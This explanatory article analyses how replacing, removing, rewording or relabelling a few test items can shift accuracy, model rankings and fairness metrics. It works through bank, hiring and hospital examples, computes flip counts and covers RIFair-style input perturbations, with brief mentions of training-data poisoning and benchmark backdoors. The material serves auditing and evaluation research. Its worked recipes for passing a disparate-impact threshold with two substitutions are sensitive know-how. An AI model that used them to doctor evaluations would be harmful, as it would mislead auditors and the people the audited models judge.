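# How replacing a few test items can change reported accuracy and fairness scores

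## What does a test score measure, and what does it mean to replace test items?

Developers and auditors judge a machine learning model by running it on a test set, a fixed collection of cases with known correct answers. Each case and its answer form a test item, such as a maths problem with its solution or an old loan file with a note of whether the borrower repaid. The model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and most fairness scores compare similar shares between groups of people. Because a test set is finite, anyone who can change its contents can change the score without changing the model.

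*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the benchmarking method to one trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do anything with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. A benchmark is a test set on which many developers compete.

### From single answers to an accuracy score

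Score each item 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and write sᵢ for the score on item i. Accuracy on a test of n items is the mean of these ones and zeros:

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on 1,000 people who received loans, so it knows who repaid. The model is right when it approves a person who repaid or refuses a person who defaulted. It is right for 800 of the 1,000, so its accuracy is 80%. Each borrower counts for a tenth of a percentage point.

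The bank has already made its decisions about those 1,000 people and wants to know how the model will do on next year's applicants. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, defines accuracy for a whole population as P(Y = Ŷ), the probability that the model's prediction Ŷ matches the true outcome Y. The 80% is a good estimate of that probability only if the test items resemble the population. The bank's test items may not, because people who got a loan are not typical of people who apply for one.

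The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names the two quantities separately in a statistical guide by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Replacing items makes the two diverge. If fifty easy questions replace fifty hard ones, the new score still correctly reports benchmark accuracy on the new test, but it no longer estimates generalized accuracy for the population of questions the reader has in mind.

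*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". It splits the score on each question i into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score over many attempts at the question and εᵢ is the random deviation from that average on a single attempt. If a chatbot solves a certain problem seven times in ten, xᵢ is 0.7 for that problem, though any single attempt earns 1 or 0. Because xᵢ depends on both the model and the question, replacing questions changes the values being averaged even if the model is unchanged.

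Honest random drawing leaves some error too, because another draw would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on a random sample of items and the score on everything the sample came from. For ones and zeros with mean p it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the bank, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the 80% score, from 77.5% to 82.5%. The same score on a test of 164 questions, the length of the coding benchmark HumanEval, would have a standard error of 3.1 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The formula also assumes that items are drawn independently. Questions about the same reading passage are related, so ten of them usually provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

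*evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, treats an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result and criticises reporting that result as a deterministic measurement. The noise comes from selecting items at random, so the formula does not apply when a person picks them by hand.

### Fairness scores

The bank's borrowers fall into two groups. Group A has 800 people, of whom 500 repaid. Group B has 200, of whom 100 repaid. The model approves 400 people in group A, including 380 who repaid, and 84 in group B, including 62 who repaid. The model still makes 800 correct decisions in total. The selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, is 50% for A and 42% for B.

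| Measure | How to compute it | The bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | higher selection rate minus lower selection rate | 50% − 42% = 8 points |
| Selection-rate ratio | lower selection rate divided by higher selection rate | 42% / 50% = 0.84 |
| Difference in true-positive rates | share of A's repayers approved minus share of B's repayers approved | 380/500 − 62/100 = 14 points |
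| Individual fairness | share of people whose prediction stays the same when only their group changes | 950/1,000 = 0.95 (an assumed count) |

The difference and the ratio use the same two rates but can give different impressions. Selection rates of 10% and 2% are also 8 points apart, but their ratio is 0.2. Lawyers and regulators tend to encounter the ratio, under the name disparate impact. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, write it as P(Ŷ = 1 | G = u) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = p), where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable prediction and u and p are the unprivileged and privileged groups. The bank's ratio of 0.84 passes the usual threshold of 0.8, which they trace to the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

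Neither measure depends on whether the model's predictions were correct. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy the requirement by selecting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other at equal rates. They also point out that a perfect model can fail it. In the bank example, a model that approved exactly the people who repaid would select 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B, for a ratio of 0.80, which is worse than the flawed model's ratio.

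Their alternative, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve the favourable decision and requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the true-positive rate, to be the same in both groups. Under the bank's model, the two groups' rates differ by 14 points. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false-positive rates, where the false-positive rate here is the share of defaulters whom the model approves. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) scores equalized odds as the larger of the two gaps, which for the bank is the false-positive gap of about 15 points.

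Each of these numbers has a different denominator. One repayer in group B is 0.1% of the whole test, 0.5% of group B, and 1% of the people used to calculate group B's true-positive rate. The standard error grows as the denominator shrinks, from 1.3 points for overall accuracy to 3.5 points for group B's selection rate and 4.9 points for its true-positive rate. A count of replaced items is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the group they make up.

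Individual fairness requires that people who are nearly alike have nearly the same chances of each outcome. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines this using a measure d(x, y) of how different two people x and y are for the task at hand. The model gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, M(x) and M(y). It is fair if D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying access to d is among the hardest parts of their framework.

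Many fairness tests require a model to make the same prediction for people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) writes this requirement as f(X, A = 1) − f(X, A = 0) = 0, where f is the model's prediction, A is the attribute and X is everything else in the file. To get a score, an auditor changes the attribute in every file, runs the model again and counts the predictions that stay the same. A model can pass this test while still relying on race indirectly. If its inputs exclude race but include a browsing history that reveals it, changing the race field doesn't change the predictions, so the auditor finds no violation.

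Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, combine this narrow rule with a check for correctness. Every item is then correct and fair, correct and biased, wrong and fair, or wrong and biased. A borrower is "wrong and fair" if the model misjudges them in the same way whatever group the file shows. Because each item is scored on both correctness and fairness, a single new item can raise accuracy and lower individual fairness.

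### Five ways to change the score and keep the model

Replacing an item means removing it and putting another in its place, so the test stays the same length. A replacement is a substitution when someone chooses or writes the new item to change the score. Rewording an item changes how it is presented, for example by giving the people in a maths problem new names, but keeps the case and its correct answer. In practice, replacing and rewording can overlap. Li and colleagues reword an item by editing some of the details in a person's file, then replace the original file in the test with the edited one.

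Removing an item shortens the test, so each remaining item counts for slightly more. If the bank deletes one borrower the model got wrong, accuracy becomes 800/999. If it instead replaces that borrower with one the model gets right, accuracy becomes 801/1,000, a slightly bigger gain.

Relabelling changes the recorded answer and nothing else. Its reach depends on the score. Selection rates make no use of the recorded answer, so the bank could rewrite every "defaulted" as "repaid" without moving the selection-rate difference or ratio at all. Accuracy would move. So would the true-positive rate, and in a less obvious way, since a borrower newly marked as a repayer also joins the denominator. (Changing the group field in a file is another matter, and does shift selection rates.)

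Choosing happens before the test exists, when somebody decides which items from a larger pool to include. The selection can be skewed even if every item is genuine and correctly labelled. A reader can't detect this from the finished test set alone, so they need to know what was in the pool and how the items were chosen. There is also no original test to compare with, so it is harder to say how many items were replaced than it is for the other changes.

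### Why this is not data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, which makes the trained model itself worse. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines it as an adversary's control over a subset of the training data, through inserting or modifying samples. Solans and colleagues use such an attack to target fairness. They add training points that lower the selection-rate ratio, then measure the damage on untainted data. A substitution instead taints the test and leaves the training data clean.

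An auditor can distinguish test item substitution from model poisoning by drawing new items at random from the population and scoring the model again. A score that substitutions had inflated should fall back, give or take the standard error, while a poisoned model will still have its fault. Backdoors are an exception because this form of poisoning affects the model's output only when an input contains the attacker's trigger pattern, which randomly drawn items probably will not contain.

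NIST also describes evasion attacks, in which someone alters the inputs to a finished model so that it makes wrong predictions. The attacker may use the same editing technique as someone rewording test items, but the attacker's goal is the wrong decision, such as a car misreading a stop sign. Wrong answers on a doctored test cause harm indirectly, when a reader relies on the score.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers an adversary who controls a benchmark's test questions and reference answers but not any separate training data. The released items can poison a model only if a developer trains it on them or on examples generated from them.

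### Who is in a position to do it

A benchmark maintainer holds the files and can make all five changes, even to a test that others have already used. An outside contributor decides what to submit, how to word it and what to record as the right answer, but normally cannot change anyone else's items. Some programmes deliberately separate these roles. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one from July 2026 in which researchers and domain experts may contribute datasets, while NIST runs the tests and withholds the data from developers.

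On some public leaderboards, visitors write the test items. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types in a question, compares the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The vote serves as the answer key, so the same visitor writes the item and decides what counts as correct.

A company under audit may have nearly as much control over the test items as a maintainer does. If the auditor asks for records of past decisions, the company chooses which to hand over and may drop some as incomplete. It also maintains the fields that record each person's outcome and group. A report's author may never open an item, but still chooses which benchmarks or subsets to publish and which questions to exclude as faulty. Any of these decisions can favour one model if the author has already seen the results.

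People in these positions can change a score without meaning any harm. A maintainer may delete ambiguous questions that happened to trouble one model more than another, and a company may send the files that were easiest to export. Solans and colleagues make a similar point about training data, giving the example of annotators who systematically mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour. The same wrong labels in a test set would change that group's measured accuracy by the same amount whether or not they were deliberate.

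## How far can a few replaced items move an accuracy or fairness score?

Replacing a few test items can move a score only so far, because almost every score in common use is an average or a comparison of averages. The worst-case change, meaning the largest change that any choice of k replaced items could produce, depends on how much weight those k items carry. Accuracy weights every test item equally, so replacing a few changes it little. Many fairness scores put far more weight on a few dozen people, so replacing a few of those people can change the score much more.

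### One model's accuracy

Each item scores 0 or 1, so replacing one of a test's n items changes accuracy by at most 1/n, and replacing k of them changes it by at most k/n. On the bank's test of 1,000 borrowers, ten replacements change accuracy by at most one percentage point. Rewording or relabelling ten items has the same limit, because each edit affects only one item's score.

The upward limit is often tighter. A replacement can raise the score only if it takes out an item that the model got wrong, and there are only so many of those. If the model got w items wrong,

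largest rise = min(k, w) / n

largest fall = min(k, n − w) / n

The bank's model misjudged 200 borrowers, so replacing borrowers can raise its accuracy by at most 20 points. When a score is already high, replacing items can lower it much more than raise it. For example, a model that scores 97% on a 500-question test has 15 wrong answers and 485 right ones, so its score can rise by at most 3 points but fall by as many as 97.

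On tests that give partial credit, the same limits scale with the range of marks. If each answer earns between 0 and 10, replacing one of n items can move the mean by up to 10/n.

The bank's individual fairness score is also a plain average over the whole test, so it has the same k/n limit. Suppose someone removes a borrower for whom the model gives the same wrong result whatever group the file lists, and adds one for whom it gives the right result only with the group recorded in the file. Accuracy rises by 1/n and individual fairness falls by 1/n. Fifty such replacements would raise the accuracy of the bank's model from 80% to 85% and lower its individual fairness from 95% to 90%.

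These limits are fairly reassuring for a single model's accuracy, since faking a gain of five percentage points on a 1,000-item test requires replacing at least 50 items. They are less reassuring when readers care about a small difference between two scores.

### The gap between two models

If model A answers 410 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 404, A leads by 6 questions, or 1.2 percentage points. A's score minus B's on each question is +1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right, and 0 where both are right or both are wrong. The sum of these differences is A's lead in questions.

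Replacing a +1 question with a −1 question lowers that sum by 2, so one replacement can change the gap between the models' scores by 2/n, twice as much as it can change either score. Three such replacements tie the models at 407. A fourth puts B ahead, 408 to 406, although each model's accuracy has changed by only 0.8 points.

The flip count is the smallest number of items whose replacement or removal reverses a stated conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that model A beats model B, and A leads by L items. Replacing a question that only A answered correctly with one that only B answers correctly reduces the lead by two, so it takes L/2 replacements (rounded up) to remove the lead and more than L/2 to reverse it. If A leads by 6, for example, 4 replacements put B ahead. There are always enough questions to take out, because a lead of 6 requires at least 6 questions that only A answered correctly.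 Suitable new questions may be scarcer. If both models answer all the available new questions correctly, each replacement reduces the lead by only one, and it takes 7 to put B ahead. Deleting questions that only A answered correctly also takes 7, provided there are that many.

A longer test raises the flip count only if the lead, counted in items, also grows. Four substitutions can still reverse a 6-item lead on a test of 10,000 questions. If A keeps its 1.2-point lead on a test of 5,000 questions, it leads by 60 items and the flip count rises to 31. That is 0.6% of the test, close to the 0.8% that four items make up on the shorter test.

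Close leads also tend to come from the questions on which models are least confident. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions under 26 defensible configurations of the harness, the software and settings that present the questions and score the answers. Models next to each other on the leaderboard tied on every question they answered stably. All ten gaps between neighbours came from the questions on which the two models were least confident, which accounted for 95.7% of the mean gap.

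That experiment varied the settings and kept the questions, so it gives no flip count. It does suggest that a person who wanted to change the order would look among the questions that neither model answers reliably, since the rest of the test does not separate the two models. Shortening a benchmark to save money makes the order easier to change. *There Is No Neutral Harness* found that the questions kept after compression are the fragile ones, so the shortened test has fewer questions and a larger share of unstable ones.

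### Scores averaged over categories

Many benchmarks divide their questions into subjects, compute a score for each subject and report the plain average of those scores. This is macro-averaging. The alternative, micro-averaging, pools all the questions and ignores the subjects. With C categories and n_c items in category c, one item in that category has a weight of

1 / (C × n_c)

in the macro-average. Imagine a 500-question test with four subjects of 120 questions each and a fifth with 20. Pooled accuracy gives every question 0.2 points. In the macro-average, a question in a large subject is worth 0.17 points and a question in the small one is worth a full point, six times as much. One substitution in the small subject can move the gap between two models by 2 points. If A leads B by 1.2 points on the macro-average, a single replaced question can reverse the order.

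Giving each class equal weight is useful because it can reveal a weak class that a pooled score hides. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives a worked example of a model that classifies 80 of 100 cases correctly across three classes but finds only half the cases in one class. Pooled recall, the share of all cases that the model assigns to their true class, is 80.0%, while macro recall is 74.4% because the weak class counts as much as the others. Equal weighting also means that a few items in a small class can create or hide such a weakness.

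When no tasks have been replaced, the choice between macro- and micro-averaging may hardly matter. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genomic data, has 13 categories of very unequal size, one of which holds 30 tasks, yet its rankings of 40 models under the two averages had a correlation of 0.988. That correlation comes from ordinary results, so it puts no limit on how far someone could move a macro-average by replacing a task in one of the smaller categories, where each task has the most weight.

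*Position* (2026), a paper on claims that a model is the best available, looked more directly at dependence on a few parts of a test. One of its cases was MMLU, a language-model benchmark with 57 subjects. Many comparisons between models depended on a small subset of the averaged datasets and would reverse after minor changes to the benchmark's composition. Such comparisons became less common as the analysis widened from the top 10 models (45 pairs) to the top 60 (1,770 pairs). This would be expected if the wider set contains more pairs with a large gap between their scores. The closest comparisons, which readers also tend to care about, need the fewest changes to reverse.

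### Scores for groups of people

A selection rate, or any other rate for a group g, is an average over the n_g people in that group. Replacing one of them with another member of the same group moves the rate by at most 1/n_g. For k replacements the limit is k/n_g, which is also

(share of the whole test replaced) / (group's share of the whole test)

If a group makes up 6% of a test, replacing 0.2% of all the items can move the group's rate by 0.2/6, or 3.3 percentage points. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) finds the same kind of dependence on group size when training data is poisoned. An adversary can damage a model's fairness without hurting its accuracy, and in the paper's theorem the damage is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the data.

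Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, turn this into a flip count for the difference between two selection rates. They consider a company that gives an auditor false answers, changing some of its model's decisions from "reject" to "select" or the reverse. One false answer closes the difference by at most one over the size of the smaller group. To bring a true difference d down to a tolerance ε, the company must falsify at least

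(d − ε) × (size of the smaller group)

answers, rounded up. In their example the auditor checks 400 people in two equal groups, and the company needs two false answers to hide an excess difference of one percentage point. If the smaller group had 40 people instead of 200, one would do.

Replacing a rejected person with a selected person from the same group has the same effect on the rates as falsifying an answer, so the formula also applies to these replacements. It does not cover replacements across groups, which change both rates at once. For example, two groups might have 200 people each, with 40 selected from the first and 20 from the second. Replacing a selected person from the first group with a selected person from the second changes the rates from 20% and 10% to 39/199 and 21/201. The difference shrinks by 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a replacement within a group.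 A single replacement of any kind can change the difference by at most the sum of one step in each group. An auditor who recorded the original group sizes could detect the cross-group replacement, because the groups now have 199 and 201 members.

Changing one decision shifts a group's selection rate by a predictable amount, which can reveal the person's race or sex. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) describes a firm whose developers may not see applicants' race or sex but may ask a compliance team for the gap in selection rates between groups. The developers submit two models that make the same decision for every applicant but one. Between the two models, the gap changes by one divided by the size of that applicant's group, upward for one group and downward for the other, so the developers can tell which group the applicant belongs to. With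 groups of 940 and 60, the change would be 0.11 or 1.67 percentage points.

True-positive rates have even smaller denominators, because they count only people who deserved or needed the favourable result. Suppose a hospital tests a screening model on 60 patients from a minority group, 12 of whom have the disease. Each of those 12 is 1.7% of the group but 8.3% of the true-positive rate's denominator. If the model detects 9 of the 12, replacing one missed patient with a detected one raises the rate from 75% to 83.3%.

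*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) defines balanced accuracy as the mean of a group's true-positive and true-negative rates. Patients with the disease therefore get half the weight, however few they are. In the hospital's test, one patient with the disease moves the minority's balanced accuracy by 4.2 points and one healthy patient moves it by 1.0, while either moves plain accuracy by 1.7.

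Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, study how rates jump when denominators are this small. A rate over 12 people can take only 13 values, and the next one above 58.3% is 66.7%. A small group may also contain no positives, which leaves its true-positive rate undefined because the denominator is zero. Briscoe and colleagues warn that mishandling these cases can mislead. Suppose a group has three positives and the model misses them all. Replacing the three with negatives changes the group's true-positive rate from 0% to undefined, and software that skips undefined values would drop the model's worst result from the comparison.

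### A thousand applicants

An employer's model screens 1,000 applicants. It selects 564 of the 940 majority applicants (60%) and 27 of the 60 minority applicants (45%). The selection-rate ratio is 45%/60% = 0.75, below the usual threshold of 0.8.

For the ratio to reach 0.8 while the majority's selection rate stays at 60%, the minority's rate must be at least 0.8 × 60% = 48%. Since 48% of 60 people is 28.8, the model must select 29 minority applicants, two more than the 27 it already selects. Replacing two minority applicants whom the model rejects with two whom it selects raises the minority's rate to 29/60, or 48.3%, and the ratio to 0.806. Replacing only one would raise the rate to 28/60 and the ratio to 0.778, which is still below 0.8.

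The two replaced applicants make up 0.2% of the test set and 3.3% of its minority applicants. Replacing them changes accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the model correctly rejected the two original applicants and correctly selected their replacements, accuracy does not change, and a reader checking it for signs of tampering would find none.

There are other ways to reach 0.8 with the same applicants and the same model, but they take more items:

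| Change to the test | Fewest items needed | Share of the whole test | Share of the affected group | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace rejected minority applicants with selected ones | 2 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.806 |
| Remove rejected minority applicants | 4 | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0.804 |
| Replace selected majority applicants with rejected ones | 36 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 0.801 |
| Remove selected majority applicants | 81 | 8.1% | 8.6% | 0.800 |

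Moving the score by replacing majority-group items takes 36 replacements, 18 times as many as the two needed with minority-group items. As shares of the affected group, the replacements are almost equal, at 3.8% and 3.3%. A report that gave only the count or only one of the shares would leave out important information, because two items are easier to slip into a file than 36.

Replacements can just as easily turn a pass into a failure. If the employer had started with 29 selected minority applicants and passed, one unlucky replacement would have made it fail. Using a significance test instead of the ratio does not keep the conclusion from changing here. In the standard test for a difference between two rates, the original 15-point gap has a p-value of about 0.02, which most analysts would call significant. After the two replacements, the p-value is about 0.08, which most would not.

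If the tolerance is set on the difference in rates instead, the formula from Godinot and colleagues gives the number of substitutions needed. To reduce its 15-point difference to 10 points, the employer would need (0.15 − 0.10) × 60 = 3 substitutions.

### Why ratios are most fragile when favourable decisions are rare

One more selected minority applicant raises the minority's rate by 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the minority. Dividing by the majority's rate, p_maj, gives the step in the ratio:

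1 / (n_min × p_maj)

For the employer this is 1/(60 × 0.6), or 0.028. The majority's rate is in the denominator, so the step grows as that rate falls. Suppose the employer has few jobs to fill and the model selects 47 of the 940 majority applicants, or 5%, and 2 of the 60 minority applicants, or 3.3%. The ratio is 0.67, a clear failure, but the step is now 1/(60 × 0.05), or 0.33, so one substitution can raise the ratio to 1.0.

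A second substitution makes the model fail again. With 4 minority applicants selected, the minority's rate is 6.7% and the majority's 5% is now the lower rate, so the ratio is 5/6.7, or 0.75. With these group sizes and 47 majority selections, a model passes the threshold only if it selects exactly 3 minority applicants. A model that treated both groups alike would often select 2 or 4 and fail.

The number of minority applicants selected explains the pattern better than the size of the group. As long as the minority has the lower selection rate, each additional minority applicant selected raises the ratio by a fixed amount. As a fraction of the current ratio, that amount is one divided by the number of minority applicants already selected. One more selection therefore raises the ratio by 3.7% if 27 have been selected, and by 50% if only 2 have. The increase is 50% whether the model selected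 those 2 from 60 minority applicants or from 6,000.

The difference in rates avoids these jumps. In the example with few jobs, one substitution moves it by 1.7 points, just as it did when the model selected most of the majority. But when both rates are below 10%, the difference is always less than 10 points, so a model that selected nobody from the minority would pass a 10-point tolerance. When few people are selected, an auditor therefore has to choose between a ratio test whose result one substitution can reverse and a difference test that may miss exclusion.

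### Worst-group scores and small subgroups

Some reports give the score of the group that the model serves worst, because the average can be high even when the model does badly on a small group. Suppose a test contains groups of 700, 240 and 60 people, and a model's accuracies on them are 85%, 80% and 75%. The worst-group accuracy is 75%, measured on only 60 people. Replacing 3 people in that group whom the model misjudges with 3 whom it judges correctly raises the worst-group accuracy to 80%, while overall accuracy rises by 0.3 points.

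Raising the worst-group score further takes many more replacements, because two groups are now tied for the lowest score. Reaching 85% requires replacing 12 people in the group of 240 and 3 more in the group of 60. Lowering the worst-group score requires changes in only one group. Replacing six people in the smallest group would take the score from the original 75% down to 65%, however accurate the model is on the other groups.

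Small groups are more likely to score lowest by chance because their standard errors are larger, though the lowest-scoring group isn't always the smallest. If one group is a hundredth the size of another, its mean will typically be ten times as far from its true value. If a model served twenty groups equally well, the lowest observed score would probably belong to one of the small groups, and the highest probably would too. For this reason, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) urges caution with scores based on the largest gap between any two groups.

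The worst-off subgroup can change even when the test items stay the same. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* reports a different worst-off subgroup in roughly 53% to 64% of pairs of ordinary training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's arbitrary starting point. Those runs changed the model and kept the items, so they do not measure the effect of replacing items. They do show that the gap between the worst-off subgroup and the next is often small, so replacing a few items can change which subgroup is worst off.

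Auditors who want to protect people who belong to several categories at once, such as older Black women, have to work with smaller groups, because each added category divides the test further. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) give the example of Adult, a widely used set of US census records, which contains so few older Black people that estimates of a model's performance on them are badly off. They point out that evaluation is least accurate for the groups on which models tend to be least reliable.

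Their remedy is to train a second model on the test data and have it generate many synthetic members of the small group. In their experiments, this gave better estimates than the real test data alone. It reduces noise but probably protects less well against substitution, because the generator learns from the same few real people, and anyone who replaced some of them would also influence the synthetic ones. For example, a thousand synthetic patients generated from 12 real ones do not have the same flip count as a thousand real patients.

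Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, ask how small a group can be before an audit of it becomes pointless. They object that a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. Their alternative is a significance test that adapts to group size, and they use it to calculate how many rejections a group must suffer before the evidence of unfair treatment passes the usual 5% level. The answer depends on how common rejection is overall. For a group of 10,

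- if the model rejects 30% of everyone, at least 6 of the 10 must be rejections;
- if it rejects 40%, at least 8;
- if it rejects 50%, at least 9.

When the model rejects 90% of people overall, no group of fewer than 35 people can show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if the model rejects all of them. Rejection rates that high are often found in jobs, grants and university places.

This test stops auditors from reading too much into tiny groups, but its cutoff is as sharp as any other. If the overall rejection rate is 30%, 6 rejections in a group of 10 count as evidence of unfairness. Replacing one of the 6 rejected applicants with a selected one removes that evidence. The flip count is 1, which is 10% of the group but 0.1% of a test set of 1,000 people.

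### What it takes to find the replacements

All these limits assume that suitable replacements exist and that somebody can find them. In the worst case, one new question could change the gap between two models by 2/n if B answers it correctly and A does not. The 2/n limit doesn't indicate how long it would take to find such a question.

When the replacements come from a pool of genuine items, the model's own results give a rough estimate of how many items someone must check to find suitable ones. The employer's model selects 45% of minority applicants, so this takes little searching. Someone who draws spare minority files at random will need about 2.2, on average, to find one selected applicant, and between four and five to find the two that lift the ratio above 0.8.

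Reversing the order of two models takes more work. If B is right and the other model is wrong on 5% of new questions, finding one such question takes 20 candidates on average, so the four substitutions in the 500-question example take about 80. When a decision is rare, one substitution can move a ratio further, but suitable items are often harder to find. In the version of the hiring example with few jobs, one substitution moves the ratio from 0.67 to 1.0, but the model selects only one minority applicant in 30, so finding that replacement means searching about 30 files.

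The search also requires knowing which current items count against the model and running the model on the candidates. Someone who knows only which of the bank's 1,000 borrowers the model misjudged, and replaces them with new borrowers chosen at random, still gains an average of 0.8 correct answers per replacement, because the model judges 80% of borrowers correctly. Someone who also doesn't know which borrowers the model misjudged gains nothing on average.

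Someone who can write or edit items can create suitable replacements instead of relying on chance to find them. Li and colleagues built a method that starts with a real person's file, finds the detail that would move the prediction furthest in the desired direction if changed, and replaces it with another realistic value. The method repeats this until the model's prediction for the file has the intended combination of right or wrong and fair or biased. How many replacements someone can create this way depends on how easily small edits change the model's predictions, which varied widely between the models they tested.

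## What happened when researchers replaced or reworded test items on purpose?

In *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, Li and colleagues also replaced some items in a test set with edited files that their method produced, then scored the same model again. One set of replacements raised its accuracy from 84.37% to 99.98% and lowered its individual fairness from 95.29% to 83.69%. Another set lowered accuracy to 67.85% and raised individual fairness to 97.07%. A reader who saw only one of these results would have thought the model either nearly perfect or mediocre but unusually fair. Li and colleagues write that this takes replacing "only a small subset of items", though their scores imply that it takes about a sixth of the test.

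### How one edit can raise accuracy and lower fairness

The work covers seven types of model and four datasets. Adult contains US census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Bank contains records from a bank's marketing campaign, COMPAS records whether criminal defendants reoffended, and Employment uses census records to predict job status. Each person's record has a counterpart that differs only in the protected details. Li and colleagues take their four-way table of outcomes from *Accurate Fairness*, an earlier paper by Li, Wu and Su, which warned that improving only accuracy or only individual fairness can reduce the other.

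| | Same prediction for both files | Different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the person | correct and fair: counts towards both scores | correct and biased: counts towards accuracy only |
| Wrong for the person | wrong and fair: counts towards fairness only | wrong and biased: counts towards neither |

If TF, TB, FF and FB are the shares of items that are correct and fair, correct and biased, wrong and fair, and wrong and biased, then

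accuracy = TF + TB

individual fairness = TF + FF

TF + TB + FF + FB = 1

Accuracy and fairness scores move in opposite directions when items change from "wrong and fair" to "correct and biased", or the reverse. RIFair, the method Li and colleagues use to find suitable edits, moves items between these categories by changing the same detail in both the person's file and the counterpart's.

In an invented example, a model predicts that a person earns more than $50,000 whenever its score for their file is above 0.50. It gives 0.46 to the file of a man who does earn that much and 0.42 to the matching file for a woman. Both predictions are wrong but agree, so the item counts as incorrect and fair. Rewording the job description in both files then adds 0.05 to each score. The man's file now passes at 0.51, while the woman's still fails at 0.47. The item now counts as correct and biased, even though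 both files received the same edit. The model scored the woman's file lower both times, but the gap affected the predictions only once the cutoff fell between the two scores.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Input Perturbations to Robust Accurate Fairness*, the first version of this work, found such edits with calculus. They start from the model's loss, a number that grows as a prediction moves away from the truth. For a small edit Δx to one detail x,

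change in the person's loss ≈ (slope of the loss at the person's file) × Δx

change in the counterpart's loss ≈ (slope of the loss at the counterpart's file) × Δx

The edit Δx is the same in both lines, but the slopes can differ, and the search looks for details and directions that exploit this difference. Raising only the counterpart's loss leads towards a correct but biased item, and raising both losses leads towards a wrong but fair one. Li and colleagues call an edit benign if it lowers both losses, which leads towards a correct and fair item.

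In that first version, only 22.4% of the items were still correct and fair after harmful edits, on average over four datasets. Benign edits then made 58.4% of the harmed items correct and fair. A company under audit would find the benign edits more useful because they raise both accuracy and fairness scores. But the 58.4% comes from items already changed by harmful edits, so it is weaker evidence about items that a model misjudges in their original form.

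RIFair also has a form for models that read text. It turns each record into a short description of the person, deletes the words one at a time to find which ones affect the prediction most, and then tries synonyms for those words until the item falls in the chosen cell of the table. This form uses only the model's outputs, not slopes. In tests on four text models, with edits limited to the 20 most important words, 59% of pairs withstood every attempt to make them wrong or biased, leaving 41% that someone could use to lower a score.

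The results also depend on the score, so an auditor who checks only correctness or only fairness can miss most of the damage from the edits. When Li and colleagues aimed their edits at wrong and fair outcomes, the models' resistance averaged 71% on a measure of correctness and 94% on a measure of fairness. When they aimed at correct and biased outcomes, the figures were 93% and 82%.

In one variation, RIFair edits the same detail in both files but uses different words, such as "Lady" in one and "Feminine" in the other. This raised the share of pairs that became correct and biased from 7.9% to 18.0%, and the share that became wrong and biased from 6.5% to 19.5%. The share that became wrong and fair hardly changed, from 22.0% to 24.7%. However, the two files now differ in wording as well as in a protected attribute, so some of the added measured bias may be a model's sensitivity to odd synonyms.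 That is a fault, but a different one from treating people unequally because of race or sex.

### How small was the small subset?

On a test of n items, replacing one item changes accuracy by at most 1/n, so the replaced share of the test must be at least as large as the change in accuracy. The first set of replacements raised accuracy by 15.61 percentage points, which required replacing at least 15.6% of the items. The second lowered accuracy by 16.52 points, which required replacing at least 16.5%. On a test of 10,000 people's files, that would be at least 1,561 and 1,652 files. These minimums assume that every replacement moved accuracy in the intended direction.

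The first result is also about as large as a substitution can produce. The model misjudged 1,563 of 10,000 people before the replacements and 2 afterwards, so the replaced files must have included nearly every file it got wrong.

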